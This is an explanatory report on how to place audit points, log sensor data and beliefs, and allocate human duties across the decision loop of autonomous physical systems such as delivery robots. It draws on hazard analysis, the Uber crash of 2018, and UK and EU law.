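# Accountability and audit points in the decision loop of autonomous physical systems

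## The decision loop and what accountability requires of it

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and moves things in the physical world. Robots, drones, self-driving cars and industrial control systems are all examples. Some now work with nobody at the controls, including robotaxis and the small wheeled robots that deliver parcels. Each machine repeats the same kind of cycle. It reads its sensors, works out what is around it, chooses an action and carries it out, and the result feeds into the next cycle. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018) point out in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* that nobody can test such a machine completely, because it works alongside other systems that its designers did not know in advance.

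When an autonomous machine injures someone or loses a parcel, people will want to know what happened and who must answer for it. How well they can find out depends on what the builder and operator decided long before about which moments in the loop leave evidence, which ones a person watches, and which actions must pass a check. An audit point is a place in the loop where someone captures evidence or makes a check that a named party can later examine. Deciding where to put audit points requires a picture of the whole loop, including what happens after the machine has moved.

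### One robot, seven stages

A delivery robot might travel along the pavement at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and decide what to do five times a second. It would cover 30 centimetres between decisions. A 900-metre delivery would take ten minutes and involve 3,000 decisions, nearly all of which would be of no interest to anyone.

This report divides the decision loop into seven stages for convenience. No standard prescribes this division, and real software often merges two stages or runs several at once.

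| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What disappears unless someone captures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser echoes, wheel rotation, satellite signals | Readings with times attached | The raw readings, and the fact that a sensor was dirty, late or silent |
| Interpretation | Readings, a map, earlier estimates | A list of objects with positions and confidences | The rival interpretations, such as a 30% chance that the "bin" was a child |
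| Decision | The object list, the destination, the rules | A command, such as "slow to 0.5 m/s" | The options the software rejected, and why |
| Action | The command | Motion of the wheels | The gap between the command and the motion, on ice for example |
| Outcome check | Later readings, a photograph of the doorstep, the customer's reply | A finding: delivered, failed or harmful | The state of the doorstep at that minute, and near misses that left no mark |
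| Settlement | The finding, the contract, any claim | A fee, a refund or compensation | The link between the money and the trip behind it |
| Learning | Stored trips, corrections by staff | New software, maps or thresholds | The version that drove on the day, and which trips changed it |

The stages of the loop run on very different timescales. The robot repeats the steps from sensing to action five times a second. It can check each small movement almost at once, but the check on the whole delivery happens once per parcel. A compensation claim may take months to settle, and a software update may use data from thousands of trips.

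*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a design for recording the decisions of warehouse robots. For every object the robot detects, TRACE stores a class, a position and a confidence, along with the sensors that contributed and the weight of each. A graph links each inference to the observations behind it. The entry for the chosen action includes the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it. A last layer measures how far the actual motion departed from the intended one. In Temel's worked example, the robot detects a worker at 1.5 metres, computes a collision risk of 0.70 and stops. The record adds that the robot would have slowed instead at 2.0 metres or more, and would have carried on at a risk below 0.2. An investigator who would otherwise know only that the robot stopped can then argue about whether those thresholds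 were sensible.

Temel tested TRACE only in simulation, over 500 decision cycles, and reports that the records were enough to reconstruct 98.1% of the decisions, though the paper also counts 23 failures, which would make it 95.4%. Neither figure transfers to a real robot, because both largely reflect the component failure rates Temel chose for the simulation. The storage estimate is more useful. At 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, the delivery robot would produce 36 to 90 megabytes an hour, though records of that size are too small to include the camera images.

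### What the older loops leave out

Most earlier models of the loop end before TRACE's last step, the check on the robot's own motion. The classic one in robotics is sense-plan-act. *Autonomous Systems Architectures*, a textbook chapter, explains that the software builds a model of the world from sensor readings, plans on that model, passes the plan to lower-level controllers and returns to sensing. An auditor can at least find the planning step, but the cycle can be too slow on modest hardware. Robotics researchers responded with layered designs in which simple behaviours react directly to the sensors and higher layers override them. These are faster, but the reasons for any one decision are hard to isolate, and the chapter finds the same fault in many of the hybrid designs that followed. One remedy it offers is a governor, a separate component that approves or rejects each proposed action,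 so that people can at least inspect where the safety decision is made.

Two other loops come from outside robotics. John Boyd, a United States Air Force officer, devised the observe-orient-decide-act loop for combat, where the aim is to complete the cycle faster than the opponent. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM set out the idea of autonomic computing, in which computer systems manage themselves. Its standard loop consists of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution around a shared store of knowledge. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) adds a validation step to the autonomic loop, on the principle that no proposed act goes ahead without authorisation.

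In all of these, the consequences of an action return only as the next set of readings, which are enough to steer by but do not establish whether the customer got the parcel. An outcome check compares the result with what the operator promised someone else, and settlement brings in parties who have money at stake and therefore a reason to dispute the finding. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), which deals with payment and trust among software agents, points out that a payment record proves only that funds moved.

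It separates four things that someone may need to prove: that the task ran, that the result met the agreed conditions, that the payment matches the books, and who is responsible for a failure. Suppose the robot leaves a parcel at number 14 when the address was number 41. Its log proves that it drove there and opened its lid, and the photograph of the door shows that the delivery failed. The accounts may still balance, with the fee in the operator's bank. Nobody has yet established whether the fault lay in the address file, the map or the software that reads door numbers. Settlement has to cover both the fee for the work and compensation for any harm.

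### General-purpose models in the decision stage

Until recently, the decision stage used software that engineers had written or trained for that kind of machine. General-purpose language models can now do this job, at least in trials. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. No model reliably loaded a dishwasher, but every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, the skill closest to pavement delivery. The robotics company XDOF also had Astra operate real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) gives its average success rate as 41.2%, against 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier.

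In the simulated test, each model first practised a task for five episodes and kept only the notes and code it had written along the way. The scored episodes started from a copy of those files. Because the files were part of what controlled the robot, an investigator who had the model's version number but not the files could not account for the robot's behaviour. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, contrasts such agents with older controllers, which engineers can freeze, review, test and seal as a version. What an agent does on a given turn depends on what it has read, what it remembers, which tools it has and to whom it has delegated work.

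### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability is a party's duty to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability, but it identifies a common core in which one party gives an account and another may demand one. The process begins with information, moves on to debate and ends in a judgment, which may lead to a sanction, compensation or a change of procedure. If a robot blocks a wheelchair ramp, for example, the operator sends the city's licensing office the record of the trip, the office asks why the map lacked the ramp, and it then orders a correction. A log on its own is not an account, because the debate requires someone who can answer further questions.

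Causal responsibility concerns whose conduct or which component caused the outcome. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew, intended and were able to do. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty, and it can fall on a party that was not at fault. A person can also cause an outcome without being accountable for it. In an example that Cranefield and Oren borrow, a passenger leaves a bus seat empty and the strangers on either side of it meet and later marry, but nobody holds the passenger accountable for the marriage.

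All four can fall on different parties in a single accident. Suppose the delivery robot runs into an elderly man and breaks his wrist. A brake part failed in the cold because of a defect that its supplier could not have discovered, so the supplier's part caused the accident. A shift manager had read three reports of long stopping distances that morning and left the robots on the street, so most people would hold the manager morally to blame. The operating company holds the city permit and must explain the accident to the licensing office. Local law makes the registered owner pay regardless of fault, and the owner is a leasing firm that had no part in operating the robot.

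Kacianka and Pretschner applied their formal model of accountability to a case based on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The parties they list include Uber, which programmed and configured the car, the safety driver, who they assume could always intervene, and Volvo, which built the chassis. They observe that the driver's conduct was the easiest to prove, because there was a video and there would be testimony. It was much harder to establish what Uber knew and when. This difference in evidence can bias an inquiry towards the person nearest the machine, which is a good reason to record the company's decisions as carefully as the vehicle's.

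Researchers disagree about whether the machine itself could be accountable. Kacianka and Pretschner think it is pointless to trace accountability only as far as the machine, since nobody can reasonably punish it. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in giving and demanding accounts, and imagine an operator who questions rescue robots one after another about a late delivery of supplies. The positions are compatible in practice, because a robot can supply much of the account while a person or a company bears the consequences.

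### Why physical action is harder to audit

Most methods for auditing automated decisions were developed for software, where an operator can often reverse a mistake. Goujon's design for company information systems requires every act that the software carries out autonomously to be reversible. An administrator can restore a database from yesterday's copy, but nobody can undo the damage to a person's injured wrist or return the pavement to how it was before a collision. Any check meant to prevent a robot from causing harm therefore has to come before the movement, and auditors have to rely on the record afterwards because the original scene no longer exists.

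The record is also incomplete, and better logging cannot fully fix this because a robot can log only what its sensors detect. Kacianka and Pretschner's formal model has a separate category for events that somebody recorded but the system missed. They want this category to be as small as possible because a missed event often leads to an error. If a cyclist approached outside the view of the delivery robot's cameras, the robot's log will show no sign of a gap, and the cyclist will appear only in a shop's security footage or a witness's memory.

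An investigator can replay the stored readings through the same software to see whether it issues the same command, though small timing differences between runs may change the result. The more interesting test is whether a different version would have avoided the collision, but the recording is only accurate until the robot's motion departs from the original. If the new version brakes 0.4 seconds earlier, the robot would be up to 60 centimetres behind its recorded position, and the stored images would no longer match what its cameras would see. A simulator has to supply the rest of the scene, including a guess about how the woman in the recording would have moved in response.

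### Five conditions for an auditable action

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions a system must meet before an audit after the event can reach a defensible verdict. It deals with software agents that send emails, query databases and make payments. It defines the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. Each term has its own condition, and the verdict fails if any one of them is missing.

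| Condition | The auditor's question | What the delivery robot's record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The commanded speed and the measured motion |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Retries, fallbacks, requests for remote help and the replies |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the action broke a rule? | Every quantity that the rule mentions |
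| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the order to the motor, with software versions and human approvals |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection that exposes later changes, such as a chain of hashes or a signature |

A policy check can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that it must return "undecidable" whenever the rule depends on a field that the record format lacks. For example, if the rule is to stay one metre from pedestrians and the log stores only whether a pedestrian was present, logging more often will not help.

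This condition is also the hardest for a physical system to meet. A software agent's log can record a database query exactly, but the robot's log holds only an estimate of a distance. If the log contains 1.1 metres and the true distance was 0.9, a mechanical check wrongly returns "comply" even though no field is missing. The framework provides for missing values but has no separate way to represent mistaken ones. A sensible fix is to store the margin of error with the estimate. With a margin of 0.2 metres either way, any reading between 0.8 and 1.2 metres leaves the one-metre rule undecidable.

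Action recoverability suffers for a similar reason, since a machine told to stop on wet leaves may slide before it stops. Attribution becomes harder because pedestrians and the weather affect the outcome but aren't part of any chain of delegation. Evidence integrity carries over best, because a signature protects a laser scan as well as it protects an email, although it cannot correct errors caused by a dirty lens. Nian and colleagues allow that machines with physical side effects may need conditions beyond their five. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and their supporting evidence comes from their own tools.

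### Three instruments and their time scales

Builders and operators have three main tools for meeting these conditions. Formal proof, which takes the longest to prepare, demonstrates mathematically that a model of the system has a property under stated assumptions. For example, a proof might establish that the delivery robot can always stop short of a stationary obstacle if its brakes reach a certain strength, its sensors have a certain range and each decision arrives on time. The proof can take weeks or months to complete before the robot is deployed, but a runtime monitor, a simple component that tests each proposed action against a rule, can then apply the result within milliseconds. Because the proof assumes the braking strength, it does not show whether the brakes are that strong on a frosty morning.

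Human overseers take seconds at best to respond. If a remote supervisor needs two seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the robot makes ten more decisions and travels three metres in that time. People are therefore poorly placed to catch a sudden error, but much better placed to advise a robot that has stopped and requested help, or to spend a week deciding whether to release new software. With human oversight, an investigator can establish that a named person had the authority to intervene and what that person chose to do, but also needs to know what the person could see at the time to judge the choice fairly.

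Protected records can show, months later, what the system took in, what it chose and what it did. If they are tamper-evident, an auditor can also detect later alteration or deletion. Records cannot prevent an action by themselves, but they can be combined with a check that can. Nian and colleagues measured the delay from a gate that examined each software agent's action before execution and wrote a signed entry. The gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, about 4% of the delivery robot's 200-millisecond cycle, and one action in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays look small, but the robot makes 18,000 decisions an hour, so about 180 of them would fall in the slow group. A check that stands between a robot and a pedestrian needs an upper limit on its delay, which these measurements do not provide.

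Nian and colleagues also explain why no single moment is enough for an audit. Before deployment, a reviewer can inspect the code and its settings but cannot see how the system will behave. During operation, a monitor can block actions and create protected evidence of them, but only if they pass through it. Afterwards, an investigator can combine evidence from several parties but cannot add a field that nobody recorded.

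## Deciding who answers for each stage before the system runs

The builder and operator of a delivery robot need to agree on who has which duties before its first trip. If nobody had the job of testing its brakes in cold weather, an investigator can point out the gap after an accident but cannot show that anyone neglected the test. To assign the duties, the builder and operator list the parties, state what the robot may do and where, work out which commands could lead to harm, and name someone to answer for each. They then check whether the people they named could do the job.

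### The parties and the machine's authority

The list for the delivery robot would include the suppliers of parts such as the brakes and the laser scanner, the manufacturer that assembles the robot and writes its software, and the operator that runs the fleet. It would also include the remote assistants who advise robots that ask for help, the leasing firm that owns the robots, and the customers who use them. One company may hold several of these roles, but they are still worth listing separately, because a manufacturer that runs its own fleet today may sell the fleet next year.

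Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, describe a way to draw up such a list. They start with the people, organisations and AI components involved in daily operation, add what each produces or relies on, and then trace those things back to the development jobs behind them. This turns up parties that an organisation chart would miss. For example, the remote assistant relies on live video, so someone has to keep the mobile connection working, and that may be a telephone company that doesn't know a robot depends on it.

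The robot's own software belongs on the list too, but only as something that performs tasks. Porter, Ryan and colleagues argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that an AI system cannot have legal or moral duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. If a draft makes the collision-avoidance system responsible for stopping, the team still has to name who answers for that system.

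The next step is to state what the machine may do and in which operating domain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers self-driving road vehicles in Great Britain, offers a good model. An authorisation under the Act must identify the self-driving feature and specify whether it needs a person on board who can take over, how it switches on and off, and in which locations and circumstances it is safe. The equivalent for the delivery robot might allow it to travel at up to 1.5 metres per second on the pavements of listed streets, between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., at temperatures above 3°C. "Suitable weather" would be much less useful than a temperature limit, because if the robot slid on frost, nobody could establish afterwards whether it had been outside its domain.

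### Finding the unsafe control actions

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that might break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. It can therefore also find accidents in which every component works correctly but the components interact badly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains in applying it to a hospital robot. Published accounts divide the method into three, four or five steps with much the same content. The version in *RL-STPA* (2026) has five:

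1. Define the purpose. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as an injured pedestrian, and the hazards that can lead to them, such as a robot standing in a traffic lane. It also decides what counts as part of the system.
2. Model the control structure. A diagram shows each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Controllers can be people, teams or programs, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes. The robot's software commands the wheels, a remote assistant can halt the robot, and a shift manager can recall the whole fleet.
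3. Identify the unsafe control actions. The team takes each command in turn and asks in what circumstances it would create a hazard.
4. Identify the loss scenarios. The team works out why each unsafe control action might happen.
5. Derive the safety requirements, which are constraints meant to prevent those actions.

The third step is the most laborious. A command is rarely unsafe in itself, so the team considers four ways in which it could become unsafe in a particular context. For the robot's "stop" command, they might produce this:

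| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The robot rolls off the kerb in front of a car |
| It comes when stopping is dangerous | The robot halts halfway across the road |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot brakes a second after a child steps out |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stands on a wheelchair ramp for forty minutes |

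A system with 15 commands would give the team 60 such questions, many of them with several answers.

For the fourth step, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes two classes of scenario from Leveson's handbook. Either the controller issues an unsafe command, or it issues a good one that the machine does not carry out properly. Suppose the robot stops too late to avoid the child. The software may have mistaken the child for a bin until the last moment, or it may have commanded the stop in time but the brakes were too worn to respond properly. The first scenario points to the manufacturer and the second to the operator's workshop, so it starts to become clear at this step who might answer for each.

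STPA considers the worst case, so it lists what could go wrong but not how likely each item is, and the team has to rank the items by some other means. According to *RL-STPA*, STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need to be reinterpreted when a trained neural network makes the decisions.

### Information, time and power

A requirement such as "the robot must not enter the road while a car is approaching" does not yet assign responsibility to anyone. Naming someone is easy, but the choice is sensible only if whoever is named has the information, time and power to carry out the duty.

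Otherwise, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), organisations often hold responsible whoever approved the action or happened to be on call after an incident, even if that person could not see the relevant state of the system or had no authority to halt it. That work concerns software agents, but the pattern carries over to physical systems. Beyond the three-part test, Porter and colleagues would require a duty to be clear, suited to its context and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A shift manager whose bonus depends on deliveries per hour has a conflict when deciding whether to recall the fleet in a frost, even with a thermometer, an hour to spare and a recall button.

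The test applies to each duty separately, so the same person may pass for one and fail for another. Porter and colleagues imagine a remote operator who sees that a crewless ship is about to hit another vessel but loses the connection before sending a command. Nobody could fairly blame the operator for failing to steer, but the operator might still have been able to warn the other crew and could have had a duty to do so.

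This first draft of the duties for the delivery robot has one duty for each stage of the loop. A real version would have many more rows, each naming a person and a deputy.

| Stage | Duty | Who answers | Information | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Keep robots with dirty or faulty sensors off the street | Operator's depot manager | Inspection and self-test results | An hour before the first trip | Can withdraw a robot |
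| Interpretation | Block software that misses too many pedestrians | Manufacturer's head of perception | Test results, reports from the street | Weeks | Can refuse a release |
| Decision | Stop a robot that sets off in front of a car | Remote assistant | Fails: sees one robot in twelve | Fails: has 1 second, needs 2.3 | Has a stop button |
| Action | Replace brakes before they wear past the limit | Operator's workshop manager | Measured stopping distances | Days | Can ground a robot |
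| Outcome check | Find parcels left at the wrong door | Operator's delivery manager | Doorstep photographs, complaints | A day | Can reopen a delivery |
| Settlement | Respond to injury claims | Operator's claims manager | The trip record, medical evidence | Weeks | Can authorise payment |
| Learning | Keep untested changes to braking off the street | Manufacturer's release manager | List of changes, test results | Days | Can hold back an update |

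The remote assistant cannot fulfil their duty, because one assistant looks after twelve robots and sees only the one that has asked for help. If another robot rolls off the kerb at 1.5 metres per second and the path of the nearest car is 1.5 metres away, the robot reaches that path in one second. Even an assistant watching that robot would be too late, because they would need two seconds to react and the video is delayed by another 0.3 seconds.

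An organisation can move such a duty to a role that already has the necessary controls, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends, or it can give those controls to the role that has the duty now. Here it might do some of each. The manufacturer's safety engineer could answer for a runtime monitor that makes every robot stop at the kerb, and the assistant could become responsible for approving or refusing the crossing while the robot waits.

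The assistant now has plenty of time to look but may still be unable to see far enough. The robot needs 4.7 seconds to cross a seven-metre road. The video delay and a second between the assistant's last look and the robot's start bring the total to six seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 80 metres. If the robot's camera shows cars clearly only to 60 metres, the assistant can't meet the new duty either. At 20 miles per hour the car would cover about 54 metres, so the operator could change the operating domain to restrict these crossings to streets with that limit. A driver doing 25 on such a street would still cover more than 60 metres, and someone other than the assistant has to answer for that case.

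### Arguing that the allocation is sound

A completed table does not show that the allocation is adequate. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* project proposed a responsibility assurance case for this purpose. This document would argue, with evidence, that the developers and operators have addressed how to trace and allocate responsibility, and that the result is sufficient and complete. The project uses "tracing" to mean following a machine's decision or its outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. It uses "allocation" to mean assigning duties across the machine's life and working out in advance who would be liable and who would be morally responsible.

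A safety case has a similar form but a different conclusion. It is a kind of assurance case, which *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) defines as an auditable argument that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. The delivery robot's safety case might use last winter's braking tests as evidence that the risk to pedestrians is tolerable. If nobody has the job of repeating those tests next winter, the responsibility case would fail, even though the safety argument could be sound on the day the robot enters service. The responsibility case cannot replace the safety case, because a dangerous robot could still have a complete list of who answers for what.

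In a later York paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues propose using responsibility diagrams as evidence in the safety case. They consider the usual project-management grid, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, too coarse for the long supply chain behind a learned component. Their first diagram shows the planned roles, tasks and resources. The team then works through a set of prompts for each task, such as what would happen if it were missing, late, insufficient or assigned to the wrong party, and draws further diagrams of the consequences. In these diagrams, a person's planned task may become a causal contribution, a moral duty to explain or a legal liability, while an AI component's task can only become a causal contribution.

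The York group's main example is the Uber crash of 2018. *What's my role?* includes a table of eight findings about the crash, four of which concern Uber: its risk analysis, its safety culture, the deactivated automatic braking and the limited monitoring of the driver's attention. All four are marked as causal contributions, but their liability is listed as "not tested" because prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and the company settled the family's civil claim. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

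Ryan and colleagues already knew how the accident had happened when they drew these diagrams, so the example does not show that the method would have found the problems beforehand. They also applied the method in advance to a tool that predicts complications of diabetes, and found some missing tasks. Several of the remedies gave the doctor more to do, which could overload the doctor. The researchers say they still need to show that the method identifies and alleviates real safety problems, so for now it is probably best to treat it as a disciplined way of asking questions.

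Someone also has to challenge the answers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that an assurance case can specify who makes each claim, who disputes it, who decides between them and who revises it. It adds that appointing a critic achieves little by itself, citing the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which managers approved over engineers' objections. A critic's duty needs to pass the same test as any other, and in practice the part most often missing is probably the power to delay a release.

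### How the law divides the roles

The UK Act divides responsibility mainly between two organisations. The authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. When nobody on board is ready to take control, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act aims to ensure that both organisations are reputable, financially sound and competent. A public register must name the self-driving entity behind each authorisation, so an injured person can identify it. The government may also require each organisation to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it supplies.

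Some vehicles will drive themselves only when a person is in position to take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. This immunity has exceptions for unpaid tolls, for leaving the vehicle badly parked, and for tampering with it so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions. It also does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence.

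The Act's rules for handing back control come close to the test of information, time and power. The user must be able to perceive the vehicle's demand to take over, and must have enough time to prepare and assume control. During that period, the vehicle must keep driving safely, and it must deal safely with a user who does not respond. The user's immunity ends when the period does, unless the offence results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with the lack of response. A defendant who claims the immunity must normally prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. The outcome of a prosecution could therefore depend on the recorded time of the demand.

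None of these roles was in operation in September 2026. The official text, with annotations up to 11 June, lists the provisions on authorisation, operator licensing and the user's immunity as not yet in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must first approve that statement. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, shows that the statement was still a draft on 10 September. An encyclopaedia entry on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives late 2027 as the new date for full operation.

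Some smaller parts of the Act do apply. For example, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software since January 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a permit route for driverless taxis opened in May, but that Wayve's cars on the Uber network use private hire licences, which legally require a human. That person does not have the immunity, which requires both an authorised vehicle and a provision in force.

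The European Union's AI Act mainly distinguishes between the provider and the deployer, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as the developer and the user of an AI system. For the delivery robot, the provider would usually be the manufacturer and the deployer would usually be the company that runs the fleet. A company that does both would have both roles. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers importers and distributors. The provider of a high-risk system must, for example, assess before deployment whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements.

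The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that companies needed the technical standards first. The later date is more relevant to a delivery robot, if the robot counts as high-risk at all. In late 2026, a builder in either jurisdiction therefore cannot rely on these statutes to fill gaps in the duty table, and the parties have to write the duties into their contracts.

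### Faults an auditor can find in the allocation

Sometimes nobody holds the duty. This is obvious when an unsafe control action has no name beside it, but the gap is often harder to see because a department or committee is listed. An auditor can ask who last carried out the task and when. If the whole workshop is responsible for measuring stopping distances and nobody can produce a measurement since March, the duty has no holder in practice. The Uber case had a similar gap. Ryan and colleagues counted the limited monitoring of the driver's attention as a cause of the crash, but they identified no duty under law or a safety standard to carry out that monitoring.

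The paperwork may look perfect even when the holder of a duty lacks the control to carry it out. The auditor has to compare the time allowed for the duty with the time it takes, and the holder's computer permissions with the actions the duty requires. The auditor should also ask when the holder last used their authority. If a depot manager has not withdrawn a robot in two years, the robots may have been excellent, or the manager may have learned that head office reverses such decisions.

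It can be harder to notice that two parties are each relying on the other. Suppose the manufacturer's safety case assumes that the operator cleans the camera lens before every trip, but the operator's procedures tell staff to clean it when the robot reports dirt. If the robot wasn't designed to report a thin film of salt, it can go out with salt obscuring its camera even though both parties have followed their own documents.

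*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a structure that helps to expose mutual reliance. The supplier makes claims about a component, the manufacturer about the machine's intended use, and the operator about its actual use. Assumptions in one party's assurance case are linked to claims in another's. An assumption with no matching claim shows this reliance. An auditor can find it by comparing the documents and asking, for each assumption, which party has promised to make it true and what evidence that party keeps.

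Interviews are a useful check because people may not work as the documents suggest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats inconsistent answers as evidence that people understand differently who is responsible. An auditor could separately ask the depot manager, a remote assistant and the manufacturer's engineer who would notice a dirty lens and what that person would do next. Nobody is checking the lens if the manager names the robot, the assistant names the depot and the engineer names the assistant.

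## Recording what the system sensed and how it interpreted it

To tell whether a failure lay in sensing or in interpretation, an investigator needs one record of what the sensors delivered and another of how the software interpreted it. Suppose a delivery robot leaves the depot with dried salt on its camera and runs into a child's scooter. The operator's log reads "no obstacle ahead" for the four seconds before the impact. The salt may have hidden the scooter, which would be the depot manager's responsibility. Or the camera may have captured it clearly and the software classified it as a shadow, which would be the responsibility of the manufacturer's head of perception. The log fits both explanations.

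### What the sensors delivered

Uncompressed video takes up so much space that operators usually store a compressed version. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a neural network can respond to fine texture that compression removes, so a replay may not reproduce what the robot originally detected. A builder can measure this effect before deployment by running the software on both versions of the same footage and counting the detections that change.

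The record needs to include the time at which the sensor took each reading, on a clock that all the sensors share. If the camera's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind that of the lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances, a cyclist approaching at 7.5 metres per second will appear in two places 37.5 centimetres apart. An investigator could easily mistake that for a software fault. The record also needs to include the time at which each reading reached the software. If an image arrives half a second late, the robot may already have made two decisions without it.

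Interpreting sensor data correctly also depends on having an accurate value for the direction each sensor points. If a knock tilts the lidar by one degree, a point ten metres away will appear 17 centimetres too high or too low, which is more than the height of a typical kerb. The record should therefore include the calibration file in use and the result of the last calibration check. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document installation specifications such as the tolerance on each sensor's angle. With a similar document for the robot, an investigator could determine whether a one-degree tilt was within tolerance.

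Sensor health includes temperature, dropped frames, self-test results and any estimate of dirt on the lens. The logger must also distinguish a sensor that detected nothing from one that sent no data. If it writes a zero in both cases, the log will look the same whether the pavement was empty or the scanner had failed.

### What the software believed

At each decision, the record should list every object the software detected, with its estimated position and speed and the margin of error for each. It should also give the probability of every class the software considered, not just the most likely one. For example, object 212 might be 3.1 metres ahead, with a 55% chance of being a bin, 30% of being a child and 15% of being a dog. If the object turned out to be a child and the robot had not slowed down, a log that kept only "bin" would suggest that the perception software was badly wrong. With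 the full entry, investigators could instead examine why a 30% chance of a child did not make the robot slow down.

The software tracks each object over time and uses the track to predict where the object will go. The record should include both the tracks and the predicted paths, because a robot can classify a child correctly and still wrongly predict that the child will stand still. It should also show when the software dropped a track and started another, since the new track may lack the object's earlier movement, as happened in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

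These records are of little use without the version of the software that produced them, including the neural network's weights, the thresholds and the map. If a general-purpose model drives the robot, the notes the model has accumulated are needed too. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists versioned policies and documented updates to an agent's memory among the requirements for accountability.

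### Telling a sensing fault from an interpretation fault

Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, suggest deciding what to log by first drawing a model of what causes what. A structural causal model has the form M = (U, V, F). U contains the outside factors that the model does not try to explain, V contains the variables it does explain, and F gives a function for each variable in V that determines its value from the others. The first two stages of the delivery robot's loop could look like this:

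R = f(S, u)

B = g(R, w)

S is the real scene, R is the sensor readings and B is the software's beliefs. The function f describes how the sensors work, and u is anything that disturbs them, such as salt. The function g is the perception software, and w is any disturbance inside the computer, such as a late frame.

If the operator stored only the system's belief, the log would not show whether a wrong belief came from faulty sensing or from the software that interpreted the sensor data. If the operator stored only the raw sensor data, an investigator could see whether the image was clear but would have to rerun the software to recreate the belief. That requires exactly the same software version, and it reproduces the belief only if runtime conditions, such as timing, did not affect the original result. For example, a fault caused by a late frame disappears in the replay because the replay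 delivers every frame on time.

An investigator with both records can start with the image. If a person can see the scooter in it but the belief list omits it, the fault lies somewhere after the sensor. If the image is a grey smear, the investigator checks the health data and the depot's cleaning log. If the image is sharp but the scooter was below the camera's field of view, no component failed, and the investigator has to find out who decided that the blind spot was acceptable.

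Kacianka and colleagues warn that such modelling is highly subjective. A team that leaves dirt out of its model will probably leave it out of the log too, so the hazard analysis is a sensible place to look for missing factors.

### A storage budget

The data rates below are illustrative and assume a robot with four cameras, each producing compressed video at 5 megabits per second, and a lidar that returns 300,000 points per second at 16 bytes each. The trace, which contains the beliefs and decisions, takes 8 kilobytes per decision. This is somewhat more than Temel's estimate of 2 to 5 kilobytes, which leaves room for predicted paths.

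| Data | Rate | One hour | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 2.5 MB/s | 9.0 GB | 75 MB |
| Lidar | 4.8 MB/s | 17.3 GB | 144 MB |
| Belief and decision trace | 0.04 MB/s | 144 MB | 1.2 MB |
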